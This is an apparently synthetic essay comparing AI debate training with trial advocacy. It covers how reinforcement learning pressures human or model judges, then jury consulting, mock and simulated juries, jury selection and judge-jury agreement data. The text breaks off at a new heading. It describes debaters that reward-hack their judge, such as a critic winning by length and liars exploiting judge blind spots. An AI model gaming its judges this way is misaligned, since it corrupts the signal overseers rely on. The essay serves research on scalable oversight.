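# Optimization Pressure on Human Judges: AI Debate Training Compared with Trial Advocacy

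## Debate training, trial advocacy and the argument that connects them

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue against each other, a judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or an AI model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of techniques for supervising systems that know more than the people overseeing them.

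AI debate resembles a trial. In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, each side has an advocate whose job is to win, and a jury or trial judge, usually without expert knowledge of the matter in dispute, decides between them. People who explain debate to newcomers often argue that if jurors can sort truth from advocacy in a fraud case, perhaps ordinary people can do the same with AI debaters. How well the example of the courts supports this argument depends on how hard each kind of contestant searches for whatever persuades the judge, and lawyers and training runs search in very different ways.

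### The debate game

Irving and colleagues began by dividing tasks into three levels of difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labelling an image, and an AI system can learn them by imitation. At the next level, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize when it is done well, as with a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. At the hardest level, a person cannot even recognize a good answer, because the flaw in a bad one is too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that criticism. In debate, two systems keep finding fault with each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

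In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain equals the other's loss, and each tries to maximize its probability of winning.

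Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when the losing side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It has followed only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. But the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, because the debaters were strong and each looked for the argument that would most damage the other's case. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go between two professionals, where an amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

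"AI safety via debate" also gives a formal version, which replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and some statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. With a single AI system, the answer is yes if there exists a statement x such that H(q, x) = 1. With two, the answer is yes if there exists an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y, so Alice needs a statement that Bob cannot rebut. More rounds add more alternations between "there exists" and "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A single system reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The theorem assumes a judge with limited powers who makes no mistakes. If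 H sometimes outputs 1 for a false claim, Alice can win with a statement that fools H, unless Bob, the honest side, has a reply y that makes H output 0.

When the judges are people, the argument for debate training depends on what the authors call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater could improve on alone). They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

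"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that used images, without people or language. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name at the start. The judge had already learned to identify digits from six random pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Comparing these figures slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge was choosing among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. When the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as its win, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

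When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes had no obvious pattern. In the debates, where both sides searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of the rules. Debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. Debate raised the judge's average accuracy, but by searching, the liar could still find cases where the judge was weak and the opponent had no answer.

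The comparison with courts dates from the same month as the proposal, when OpenAI's post announcing the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018) likened the debaters to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury. The post conceded that people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe. The paper calls legal argument a useful analogy but notes two differences. Debaters choose what to argue and may both argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. Exposing one flaw in the opponent's case is also enough to win, even if the opponent made several other points.

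The first difference has shrunk in practice, because experimenters often assign one side a wrong answer so that they can count how often the truth wins. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, so one person in each debate was roughly in the position of a lawyer with a bad case. They also gave the usual rationale for adversarial trials, that a zealous advocate on each side ensures the best evidence comes out. *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, an introductory article from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, goes further by citing juries as real-world evidence that non-experts can pick the winner of a complex debate, though it adds that nobody knows how far the principle will scale.

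### Training to win

Reinforcement learning (RL) turns the game into a training method. A model produces an output and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats. In self-play, the model competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Programs trained this way had already reached superhuman strength at Go when Irving and colleagues wrote. Because human time is expensive, they expected a reward model, trained to predict human judgments, to judge most of the practice debates.

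*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent training run at Google DeepMind in which one model wrote both solutions to mathematics problems and critiques that tried to show a solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker model, frozen so that it did not change while the debaters were trained. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and formatting, the reward depended only on these votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

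Anything that wins votes therefore raises the reward. Better mathematics wins votes, and a confident tone or a longer text might too, if the judge is susceptible to them. Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal, without doing the intended task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes cases where a model learns to please its human evaluators instead of pursuing the true goal. A judge bias is a systematic tendency to be moved by something that does not bear on which side is right, and training rewards a model for exploiting it just as it rewards better mathematics.

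The general principle is Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) traces the failures of RL systems to this law and finds the same pattern wherever people codify rules. An everyday case is the news feed trained on clicks and likes, which Irving and Askell (2019) mention in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Clicks are a fair measure of what readers want until a system selects for them. The system will eventually favour headlines that exaggerate what the article offers, and clicks will rise while readers become less satisfied.

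How badly the measure fails depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search process selects behaviour that scores well on its target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, describes reward hacking as what happens when an imperfect proxy breaks down under strong optimization pressure. In debate, the proxy is the judge's verdict.

### Human judging as an empirical question

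Irving and Askell turned the worry about human judges into a research programme. They describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater exposes the bias may reach better answers than anyone could alone. But if a judge accepts misleading evidence and won't listen when the other side explains what is wrong with it, debate may lead to worse answers, because the best strategy is to exploit that weakness. They suggest that debate may work only above some threshold of judging ability, but they call this an intuition and do not know on which side of the threshold people fall.

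Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so researchers proposed experiments with people in all three roles. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. An experiment with debaters picked at random might find that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Experimenters can train human debaters and keep the ones who win, but this does not fully solve the problem, because a better strategy that nobody has tried may still exist.

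In one of the informal trials at OpenAI, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because they had simply misunderstood the question. The honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because they did not know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. One debate proves very little, but it suggests that some failures come from the format rather than from clever exploitation.

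The matter is still open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error in training signals as one of its research problems and takes much of its inspiration from Irving and Askell. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 people and found that rhetorical tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

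### The argument about courtroom evidence

Irving and Askell's proviso about winning strategies applies to trials too. Courts supply a long record of people judging between motivated professionals, but the record covers only the strategies that advocates have found. From here one can build an argument that the record flatters human judges:

1. Courtroom studies find that juries and trial judges are fairly accurate even when skilled advocates argue before them.
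2. Advocates search only weakly for what sways a judge. They can try few variations of a case, and a verdict seldom reveals which of their choices produced it.
3. RL on debate wins searches far harder. A training run can put a great many debates before the same judge and adjust the debaters after each batch of verdicts.
4. A judge's error grows with the strength of the search.
5. Courtroom findings therefore overstate how robust human judges would be in debate training.

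Robustness here means how well a judge's accuracy holds up when the contestants try to win regardless of the truth. If e(p) is the judge's error rate under optimization pressure p, courts provide a measurement of e at one fairly low value of p. Under premises 2 and 3, training applies much more pressure, and under premise 4, e increases with p, so the judge's error rate must be higher in training than in court.

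The argument concludes only that human judges are less robust in debate training than in court, and they could still be good enough for training. The size of the gap depends on whether e climbs steeply or levels off early. The argument also assumes that a single curve describes both settings, although the judges, rules and opposition all differ. Most of the ways it could fail come from this assumption.

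The most obvious safeguard against misleading the judge is an equally trained opponent. In self-play both debaters improve together, and each can learn to expose the tricks the other discovers. Error might then depend on the difference in strength between the two sides, which self-play keeps small, and hardly at all on how strong they both are. Irving and colleagues rely on this when they ask for debaters of matched ability. Kenton and colleagues found some support for it, since their solver exploited the judge much less against a critic than when it argued alone. But an opponent helps only when the judge responds to the rebuttal. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate.

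Rules could also restrain both sides. Courts exclude some relevant evidence because it might mislead jurors. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that debate could borrow such rules, either by training debaters to avoid certain arguments or by having a mediator screen them out. Kenton and colleagues similarly limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. If such limits rule out the most exploitable tactics, searching harder for ways to exploit the judge may yield little. This can also support the argument, since a debate without such limits would lack a protection that courtroom judges have.

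A court has to work mostly with the jurors it can summon, while an AI developer can test candidate judges, keep the best, train them, let them practise with feedback and combine their votes. Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently outperform their peers. Michael and colleagues suggested that developers keep correcting an AI judge with fresh human verdicts as the debaters improve, so that the debaters would not be optimizing against a fixed judge. Either measure would lower the whole error curve or flatten it.

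Finally, some features of trials make them harder to judge than debates between AI systems would be. Michael and colleagues collected the standard complaints about adversarial justice. One advocate may be more skilled than the other. American prosecutors generally have more money than the defence, as well as the help of police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers can hold back evidence and ambush an unprepared opponent. Two copies of the same model with the same information would have no such inequalities of skill or access, and long debates cost far less to run by machine than in a courtroom. If jurors do fairly well despite these handicaps, their accuracy in court could understate how well they would judge AI debates, which is the opposite of the error the argument predicts.

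## How lawyers and jury consultants find out what sways a jury

Premise 2 of the argument, that advocates search only weakly for what sways a judge, depends on how lawyers prepare for trial. One can treat their preparation as a search in which a lawyer picks up possible tactics, may try a few on stand-in jurors, uses some at trial and eventually sees a verdict. In many courts the lawyer also influences who sits on the jury. The search is probably strongest in the United States, where juries decide civil as well as criminal cases and wealthy clients hire jury consultants, who study how jurors are likely to react. Cleary, in *Scientific Jury Selection*, cites a 1999 estimate of more than 400 consulting firms in a $400 million industry.

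### Where tactics come from

Lawyers learn much of what they know about persuading jurors from one another, both directly and through practice manuals and the continuing education courses that most American states require. Consultants have added techniques from market research, such as focus groups and consumer profiling. The "reptile" strategy, for example, spread widely through these channels.

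David Ball, a jury consultant, and Don Keenan, a trial lawyer, published *Reptile: The 2009 Manual of the Plaintiff's Revolution* for lawyers who represent injured people. According to Abraham's *Shadow Tort Law* (2022), they argue that part of a juror's brain reacts like a threatened snake, with anger at anything that endangers it, so a lawyer should make jurors angry at the defendant rather than ask them to pity the plaintiff. A critique published by IADC, an association of defence lawyers, gives the core formula as "Safety Rule + Danger = Reptile".

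The work usually begins long before the trial, when the plaintiff's lawyer questions the defendant company's representative under oath. According to *Recognizing and Defeating the Reptile*, a guide for defence lawyers, the plaintiff's lawyer starts to establish safety rules during this questioning. In a case about a lorry crash, the representative might agree that a haulage firm must never needlessly endanger the public, because it would be awkward to disagree. At trial, the lawyer argues that the firm broke the rule its representative accepted and so threatened everyone on the road, including the jurors' families. The lawyer then presents a large award as a way for the jurors to protect the community.

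Ball and Keenan taught the method in day-long seminars and invited visitors to their website to join "the revolution", as Bloomberg Law's *Using Reptile Brain Theory to Help Win or Defeat Malpractice Claims* describes. By 2022 lawyers had been fighting over it in trial courts for more than a decade, but most scholars of tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, had apparently not noticed. Abraham's *Shadow Tort Law* attributes this largely to the rulings coming from trial judges and going unreviewed. Defence lawyers did notice, because they could read the published manual too. In a 2024 case that Winston & Strawn's *Combating Reptilian Tactics* recounts, the defendants quoted *Reptile* at length to show the trial judge how the other side might argue, and the judge barred any such argument. The strategy was still current in March 2026, when the New Jersey Law Journal (2026) began a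 two-part series on it.

There is much less evidence that the Reptile strategy works. Ball and Keenan have claimed nearly $5 billion in settlements and awards since 2009, according to the IADC critique. That total doesn't show how often lawyers used the strategy and lost, or what the same plaintiffs would have won without it. It also includes settlements, which no jury decided. They do seem to have tried their ideas on groups of people. CLM's *The Angry Jury Myth*, an article by consultants who work for the defence, quotes them as saying that anger alone was not quite enough, but that when they hinted at what people could do about the danger, "our research rooms suddenly filled with Reptiles".

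Watching a room's mood change is a reasonable way to get an idea for a tactic, but measuring its effect on verdicts would require an experiment. A researcher would randomly assign mock jurors to hear either the safety-rule version of a case or a conventional one. Lawyers have used, taught and resisted the strategy for some 17 years, yet there seems to be no published experiment of this kind on the strategy as a whole. The nearest work is a national survey of mock jurors on the theory's foundations, which the jury expert Christina Marinakis presented in a course from Celesq (2019), and a study in the CLM article of whether angrier mock jurors award more money. Both concern the reasons Ball and Keenan give for their strategy, which could work even if those reasons are wrong. Doubts about whether people have a reptile brain likewise do not settle whether the strategy wins cases.

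### Trying arguments on stand-in jurors

A lawyer whose client can pay for it may test an argument before relying on it. Cleary describes the usual methods. In a community survey, researchers phone 200 to 300 people chosen at random from the telephone book, read them a summary of the case and ask about their attitudes and backgrounds. In a focus group, a small cross-section of the community discusses parts of the case. A mock trial can rehearse the whole case before stand-in jurors, who hear both sides and deliberate. Consultants also offer shadow juries, made up of people who resemble the real jurors, watch the actual trial and report what they think of it. By then the lawyer has committed to most of the case and can adjust only the rest.

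These methods are good at revealing things lawyers did not expect. *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) describes a demonstration in Nashville in which a mock jury heard an invented case against a bar. A customer had fallen from the bar's mechanical bull, and later the same evening a drunk driver whom the bar had served ran into her. Afterwards the jurors said they had wanted to see the surveillance video, and some wondered whether the driver was really drunk or had just stumbled. A lawyer can act on remarks like these after hearing them once.

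It is harder to measure which of two arguments works better. Suppose a lawyer has two themes for the same case and 60 mock jurors, and a consultant assigns 30 of them at random to each theme. Random assignment means that any difference between the groups comes either from the theme or from chance, which is the advantage of experiments that *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* sets out. If n₁ and n₂ people hear the two themes, and proportions p₁ and p₂ of them vote for the client, the standard error of the difference between the proportions is

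√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce. When about half of each group of 30 votes for the client, it is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.129, or about 13 percentage points. By convention, a difference must be about twice the standard error to be distinguished from chance, so one theme has to beat the other by about 25 points. A split of 19 votes out of 30 against 11 out of 30 would barely meet that threshold. The rhetorical tactics that Liu and colleagues tested moved verdicts by 8.6 points, about a third of the gap needed.

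A lawyer does not need statistical proof, though, and can simply go with whichever theme did better. If one theme really is 10 points more persuasive, it will come out ahead in roughly 78% of such tests. The same calculation for other numbers of mock jurors, again with about half the votes going each way, gives these results:

| Mock jurors in total | Standard error of the difference | Gap that stands out from chance | Chance that the better theme leads, if it is truly 10 points better |
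|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 points | 40 points | 69% |
| 60 | 13 points | 25 points | 78% |
| 200 | 7 points | 14 points | 92% |
| 600 | 4 points | 8 points | 99% |
| 1,500 | 3 points | 5 points | over 99% |

A test on 60 people is useful but weak, and it addresses only one of the many choices in a case. The calculation also overstates the test's strength if the mock jurors deliberate before voting, because it assumes that votes are independent and people who deliberate together influence one another. Sixty people in five mock juries of twelve may provide little more than five independent observations. The result also may not hold in the real trial, particularly if the mock jurors are college students or the materials leave out cross-examination.

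In practice, lawyers often do not compare narratives. Science of Justice, a commercial podcast for plaintiffs' lawyers, complains that conventional mock trials and focus groups typically test only one. If that narrative fails, the lawyer knows that something has to change but has not tested any alternatives.

Lawyers for the telephone company MCI tested two approaches on mock juries before a 1980 trial in which MCI accused its rival AT&T of breaking competition law. Williamson (2002), in *Why Lawyers Should Use Consultants to Help Convince Juries*, takes the story from *Stack and Sway*, a book on jury consulting by Neil and Dorit Kressel. One panel heard a lawyer mention $100 million as a possible award and awarded exactly that. Another panel heard no figure and awarded $900 million. The lawyers named no figure at the real trial, and the jury awarded $600 million. The ninefold gap made it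 sensible to follow the result, but the lawyers had only one award from each panel, and two panels can differ a good deal even when they hear the same thing.

Larger samples have become easier to get online. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) recruited about 1,200 adults eligible for jury service through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person one of four wordings of a confession. With about 300 people per wording, the difference between any two wordings in a yes-or-no vote would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Cost is the only obstacle to a law firm doing the same. However, the study was less realistic than a trial, since participants read a short scenario and rated it alone, without witnesses or deliberation.

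### Simulated jurors

Language models could make testing so cheap that sample size is no longer a constraint. Wu (2026) reports in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* that some lawyers already hold mock trials before juries of language models, then revise their strategy and their message to the jury. In the Nashville demonstration, 100 simulated jurors judged the same materials as the human jurors, and the software assembled them into 10,000 different juries. Reeves and Yeykelis say this took about a hundredth of the time of the human mock trial and about a tenth of the money. They point out that lawyers can test variants of an opening statement or an exhibit as many times as they want. If simulated jurors reacted as real ones do, this repeated testing would make trial preparation more like training an AI model.

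Yeykelis is the chief executive of Viewpoints.ai, whose scientists ran the simulation, and he and Reeves present the outcome as a tie between the human and simulated juries. Both favoured the bar, the human jury by 7 to 4 and the simulated one by 7 to 5. If forced to award damages, the human jurors would have given a little over $50,000, while the simulated jurors gave $200,000. Agreement on who wins a single case is weak evidence that the simulation matches a human jury, since two juries choosing at random would agree half the time.

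Models have done less well in more careful comparisons. Harrington and Stillwell gave three models the demographic profile of each human participant and asked how incriminating such a person would find the confession, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 was off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. The human ratings differed from their own average by a mean of 2.03 points, so guessing that average for every participant would have been more accurate than using any of the models. But a lawyer choosing between two arguments does not need to predict individuals. GPT-4.1's average rating almost exactly matched the human average. Even Claude's ratings, which averaged 2.34 points too low, could be useful if they were too low by the same amount for both arguments, because the error would cancel out.

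A lawyer needs simulated jurors to respond to changes in a case as people do. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs as Jurors* by repeating a human mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied details of a sexual assault case, such as the number of accusers. Like the human participants, the models thought the defendant more likely to be guilty when there were five accusers instead of one, and when he was white instead of black. Unlike the humans, the models also reacted to how many years had passed before the accuser reported the assault. The models voted guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the humans, although they rated guilt as slightly more probable. A lawyer relying on the models would have correctly expected multiple accusers to influence jurors, but would have wrongly expected the delay to do so.

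Different models can also give a lawyer opposite advice on whether a defendant should speak. Wu had 20 models judge 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant tried to win the jurors' sympathy. The statement made no difference to the severity of the verdict in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. On average, five models were more lenient with the statement and fifteen were harsher. No people judged these cases, so there is no way to tell which models were right. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case?* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who found that the predictions of commercial AI mock jurors also differed widely from human decisions, from one another and even within the same product.

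Simulations will probably improve. Harrington and Stillwell got better results after training an open-source model on their human data, and newer models may outperform those in their study and in Sun and colleagues' study. For now, the harder a lawyer searches for arguments that sway simulated jurors, the more of those arguments are likely to work only on the simulation. A developer who trains debaters against a reward model runs the same risk.

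### Choosing the jurors

American lawyers can influence who sits on the jury, whereas debaters trained against a frozen judge cannot choose their judge. Before the trial, in a stage called *voir dire*, the lawyers or the trial judge question prospective jurors. Each side can then remove a limited number of them without giving a reason, although the Supreme Court has forbidden removals based on race or sex. Scientific jury selection means using surveys and other social science tools to decide whom to remove.

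Scientific jury selection began with the trial of the Harrisburg Seven, antiwar activists whom the US government had accused of conspiring to kidnap Henry Kissinger, among other things. According to Cleary, the sociologist Jay Schulman and his colleagues volunteered to help the defence in 1971. Polling suggested that eight in ten registered voters in the area held views unfavourable to the defendants. The team surveyed more than 1,000 residents, worked out who was most and least likely to sympathize, and used these profiles to guide selection. The jury could not agree on most of the charges and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling letters out of prison. The result was remarkable for the defence, but nobody knows what a jury chosen in the ordinary way would have decided.

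Reviewers have been lukewarm about scientific jury selection ever since. Diamond (1990), in *Scientific Jury Selection*, found that the method had modest success and made lawyers and their clients feel more confident. Researchers had not found a description of a good juror, for either side, that held across different cases. Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, concluded that the method might have some use but that the studies were too flawed to support a clear conclusion.

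In 1978, Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond came closer than most to a controlled test of jury selection. In 12 federal criminal trials, they had the jurors whom the lawyers removed watch the trial and vote as a shadow jury, which let them estimate how the jury would have voted if nobody had been removed. The lawyers were erratic at spotting jurors who would vote against them, though their choices may have changed the outcome in a few of the trials. The experiment tested lawyers' ordinary judgment, not the work of consultants. Cleary mentions other research on the same skill in which trial lawyers did no better than undergraduates.

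She also reports estimates that jury selection accounts for between 5% and 15% of the variation in verdicts, and concludes that consultants have little room to make a difference. But even a trait that explains 5% of the variance in jurors' votes can be useful to a lawyer. If the trait divides potential jurors into two equal halves, one half could vote to convict 61% of the time and the other 39%. A lawyer who knew the trait in advance would have a real advantage, at least if the other side did not know it too. In high-stakes civil cases both sides usually hire consultants, so the advantages may largely cancel out.

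A recent experiment suggests how much data could improve jury selection. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, had mock jurors fill in a questionnaire and then give a verdict on a wrongful-dismissal case. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and predicted the verdicts. For 137 of the jurors, the consultants' majority prediction was right 69.3% of the time, while a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, was right 81.8% of the time. The published accuracy figures imply that 78 of the 137 jurors took the same side. Guessing that side for everyone would have been right about 57% of the time, so the consultants clearly had some skill.

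The random forest had first been trained on the verdicts of 273 other people in the same case, while the consultants had seen no verdicts, although Murthy and colleagues describe this as a contest on equal information. The gap may therefore be due more to feedback than to a difference between machines and people. A party could get similar data by paying a few hundred people to judge its case online before the trial. It would still need the real jurors to answer the same questions, and time to use the answers. One consultant says in the ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* that in most cases consultants do not get the list of jurors until the day of the trial. Predicting how a person leans before deliberation is also easier than predicting what twelve people will decide together.

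### Learning from verdicts

Real verdicts give lawyers limited evidence of what sways juries, because lawyers get few of them and it is hard to tell what caused any given one. Williamson cites MCI's $600 million award as an example of what lawyers can gain by testing their arguments, in this case the decision not to name a figure. Cleary mentions the same award in her account of scientific jury selection, which MCI also used. MCI may also simply have had a strong case. These explanations are hard to separate because the jury gave one verdict on everything MCI's lawyers had done, and no other jury heard the same trial with one element changed.

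Even a lawyer with many trials would have trouble measuring the effect of one tactic. If a lawyer took 60 cases to verdict and tossed a coin before each to decide whether to use a certain tactic, it would have to raise the lawyer's success rate by about 25 points to stand out, by the same arithmetic as for the 60 mock jurors. The lawyer's cases would also differ from one another, whereas the mock jurors all heard the same case. In practice, lawyers use a tactic where they think it fits, so its record depends partly on the cases they chose for it.

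Most disputes never produce a verdict. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Of the 481 cases the researchers could follow to the end, 59% settled and only 31% went to trial. A lawyer who settles learns something about what the other side expected a jury to do, but doesn't see a jury react to the argument.

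The study tested how well lawyers can predict their own results. Each lawyer named the least that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving it. On average they gave themselves a 64% chance, and 57% of them succeeded. Confident lawyers succeeded more often than doubtful ones, but the difference was much smaller than their forecasts implied. Those who gave low estimates, averaging 27%, succeeded 48% of the time. UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time.

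Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with less, and about as likely to reach their goals. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that senior lawyers may take on harder cases, or may need to sound confident to keep their clients. They cite an earlier Dutch study in which criminal lawyers who handled many cases a year in one field made better forecasts. Lawyers may learn from feedback when it is frequent and the cases are alike, although the Dutch lawyers were not arguing before juries.

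Some of the lawyers also misremembered their original goals. When the researchers called after the case ended, without repeating the goal, 66% said they had achieved it, but only 57% had. Two thirds of the lawyers who fell short were somewhat or very pleased with the outcome. Lawyers who remember a failure as a success have little reason to change tactics. Some of the lawyers had also listed reasons they might fail, most often the facts of the case, followed by the trial judge or jury. Only 3.2% of the first reasons they gave concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

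A lawyer who misjudges the strength of a case may still know how to present it, just as a good salesperson may be bad at predicting sales. Lawyers are also people, and can often guess how an argument will sound to other people without testing it, so they start from a better place than random trial and error. But according to Williamson, the Kressels found that lawyers are distressingly often wrong about what jurors prefer, and verdicts correct these mistakes slowly.

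Lawyers collectively see far more verdicts than any one of them does, and courses and manuals could in principle pool what they learn. Pooling would work best if lawyers reported their losses with a tactic as readily as their wins and kept records of similar cases in which they had not used it. Ball and Keenan's $5 billion figure counts only wins and has no comparison cases. A memorable tactic can become popular on that kind of evidence if a few lawyers who used it won very large awards, whether or not it had much to do with their winning.

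## How far courtroom tactics move verdicts and awards

Academic researchers are better placed than lawyers to measure a tactic's effect, because they can assign it at random and have no case to win. Since the 1950s they have compared juries with trial judges in thousands of real trials and run many experiments on mock jurors. Most of this work concerns either who wins a case or how much money the winner gets. Findings about who wins are more relevant to AI debate, where the judge usually picks a winner, but the largest and best-documented effects of advocacy are on the size of awards.

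### Trial judges and juries on the same cases

The best-known evidence that juries are reliable comes from *The American Jury* (1966), for which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases tried by juries in their courtrooms. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor et al., 2005) repeated part of the study with 318 serious criminal trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Its researchers asked each judge for a verdict before the jury returned its own.

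| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Trial judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Trial judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Both columns split hung juries, which cannot reach a verdict, evenly between convictions and acquittals.

Much of the 75% agreement would be expected by chance, because trial judges and juries both favored conviction in most cases. In the newer trials, the trial judges would have convicted 81% of defendants and the juries convicted 68%. If each had convicted at that rate at random, they would still have agreed 61% of the time. The same calculation for the 1950s also gives 61%. So the evidence, and whatever else trial judges and juries both responded to, raised agreement by 14 to 17 percentage points out of a possible 39. Agreement also varied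 by place, from 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington.

In most disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the trial judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to juries demanding stronger proof. When the trial judge rated the evidence 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, juries convicted about half the time, while trial judges would have convicted about 65% of the time. At 5, the rates were nearly 80% for juries and over 90% for judges. The complexity of the evidence explained little of the disagreement, which is evidence against the idea that jurors are simply confused. Kalven and Zeisel had also looked for cases in which one side had the better lawyer, and they listed unequal lawyers among the minor causes of disagreement.

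*Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examined another, older explanation for jury leniency. When the evidence is close, jurors may feel free to act on values that the law tells them to ignore, such as sympathy for the defendant. Judge and jury agreed in 86% of the cases where the judge thought the prosecution's evidence strong, but in only 70% of those where the judge thought it middling. This pattern fits the explanation, but it could also arise if jurors require stronger proof than judges do. If sympathy matters most in close cases, a lawyer who can arouse it has the most to gain there.

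### Why agreement is not accuracy

The US Supreme Court relied on Kalven and Zeisel in *Duncan v. Louisiana*, a 1968 case on the right to a jury trial. According to *Liberation Reconsidered*, the Court cited their research as showing that juries understand the evidence and reach sound conclusions. But that research compared juries with trial judges and didn't check either against the truth.

If the trial judge and the jury are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

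a² + (1 − a)².

Setting this equal to 0.75 gives a ≈ 0.85, so on these assumptions both would be right about 85% of the time. (In the equation's other solution, both are wrong about 85% of the time.) Being right that often would be a good record for lay people deciding between professional advocates.

The estimate assumes that judge and jury make mistakes independently, which is hard to believe when both sat through the same trial. Suppose that in one case out of five, one side presents its evidence so misleadingly that both get the answer wrong, and therefore agree. If their mistakes in the remaining cases are independent, an overall agreement rate of 75% means that each is right in only about 64% of all cases. No amount of agreement data can distinguish this situation from one in which all their mistakes are independent. The data alone give only an upper limit on accuracy. Judge and jury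 disagree in 25% of cases, and only one of them can be right in each, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%.

This is a serious gap in the case for premise 1, that juries and trial judges are fairly accurate when facing skilled advocacy. Comparing their decisions can reveal a tactic that fools jurors but not trial judges, but a tactic that exploits a weakness they share increases agreement, which is then mistaken for a sign of reliability. The trial judge's vote was also hypothetical, and trial judges might decide differently if their vote could send someone to prison.

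### How far verdicts follow the evidence

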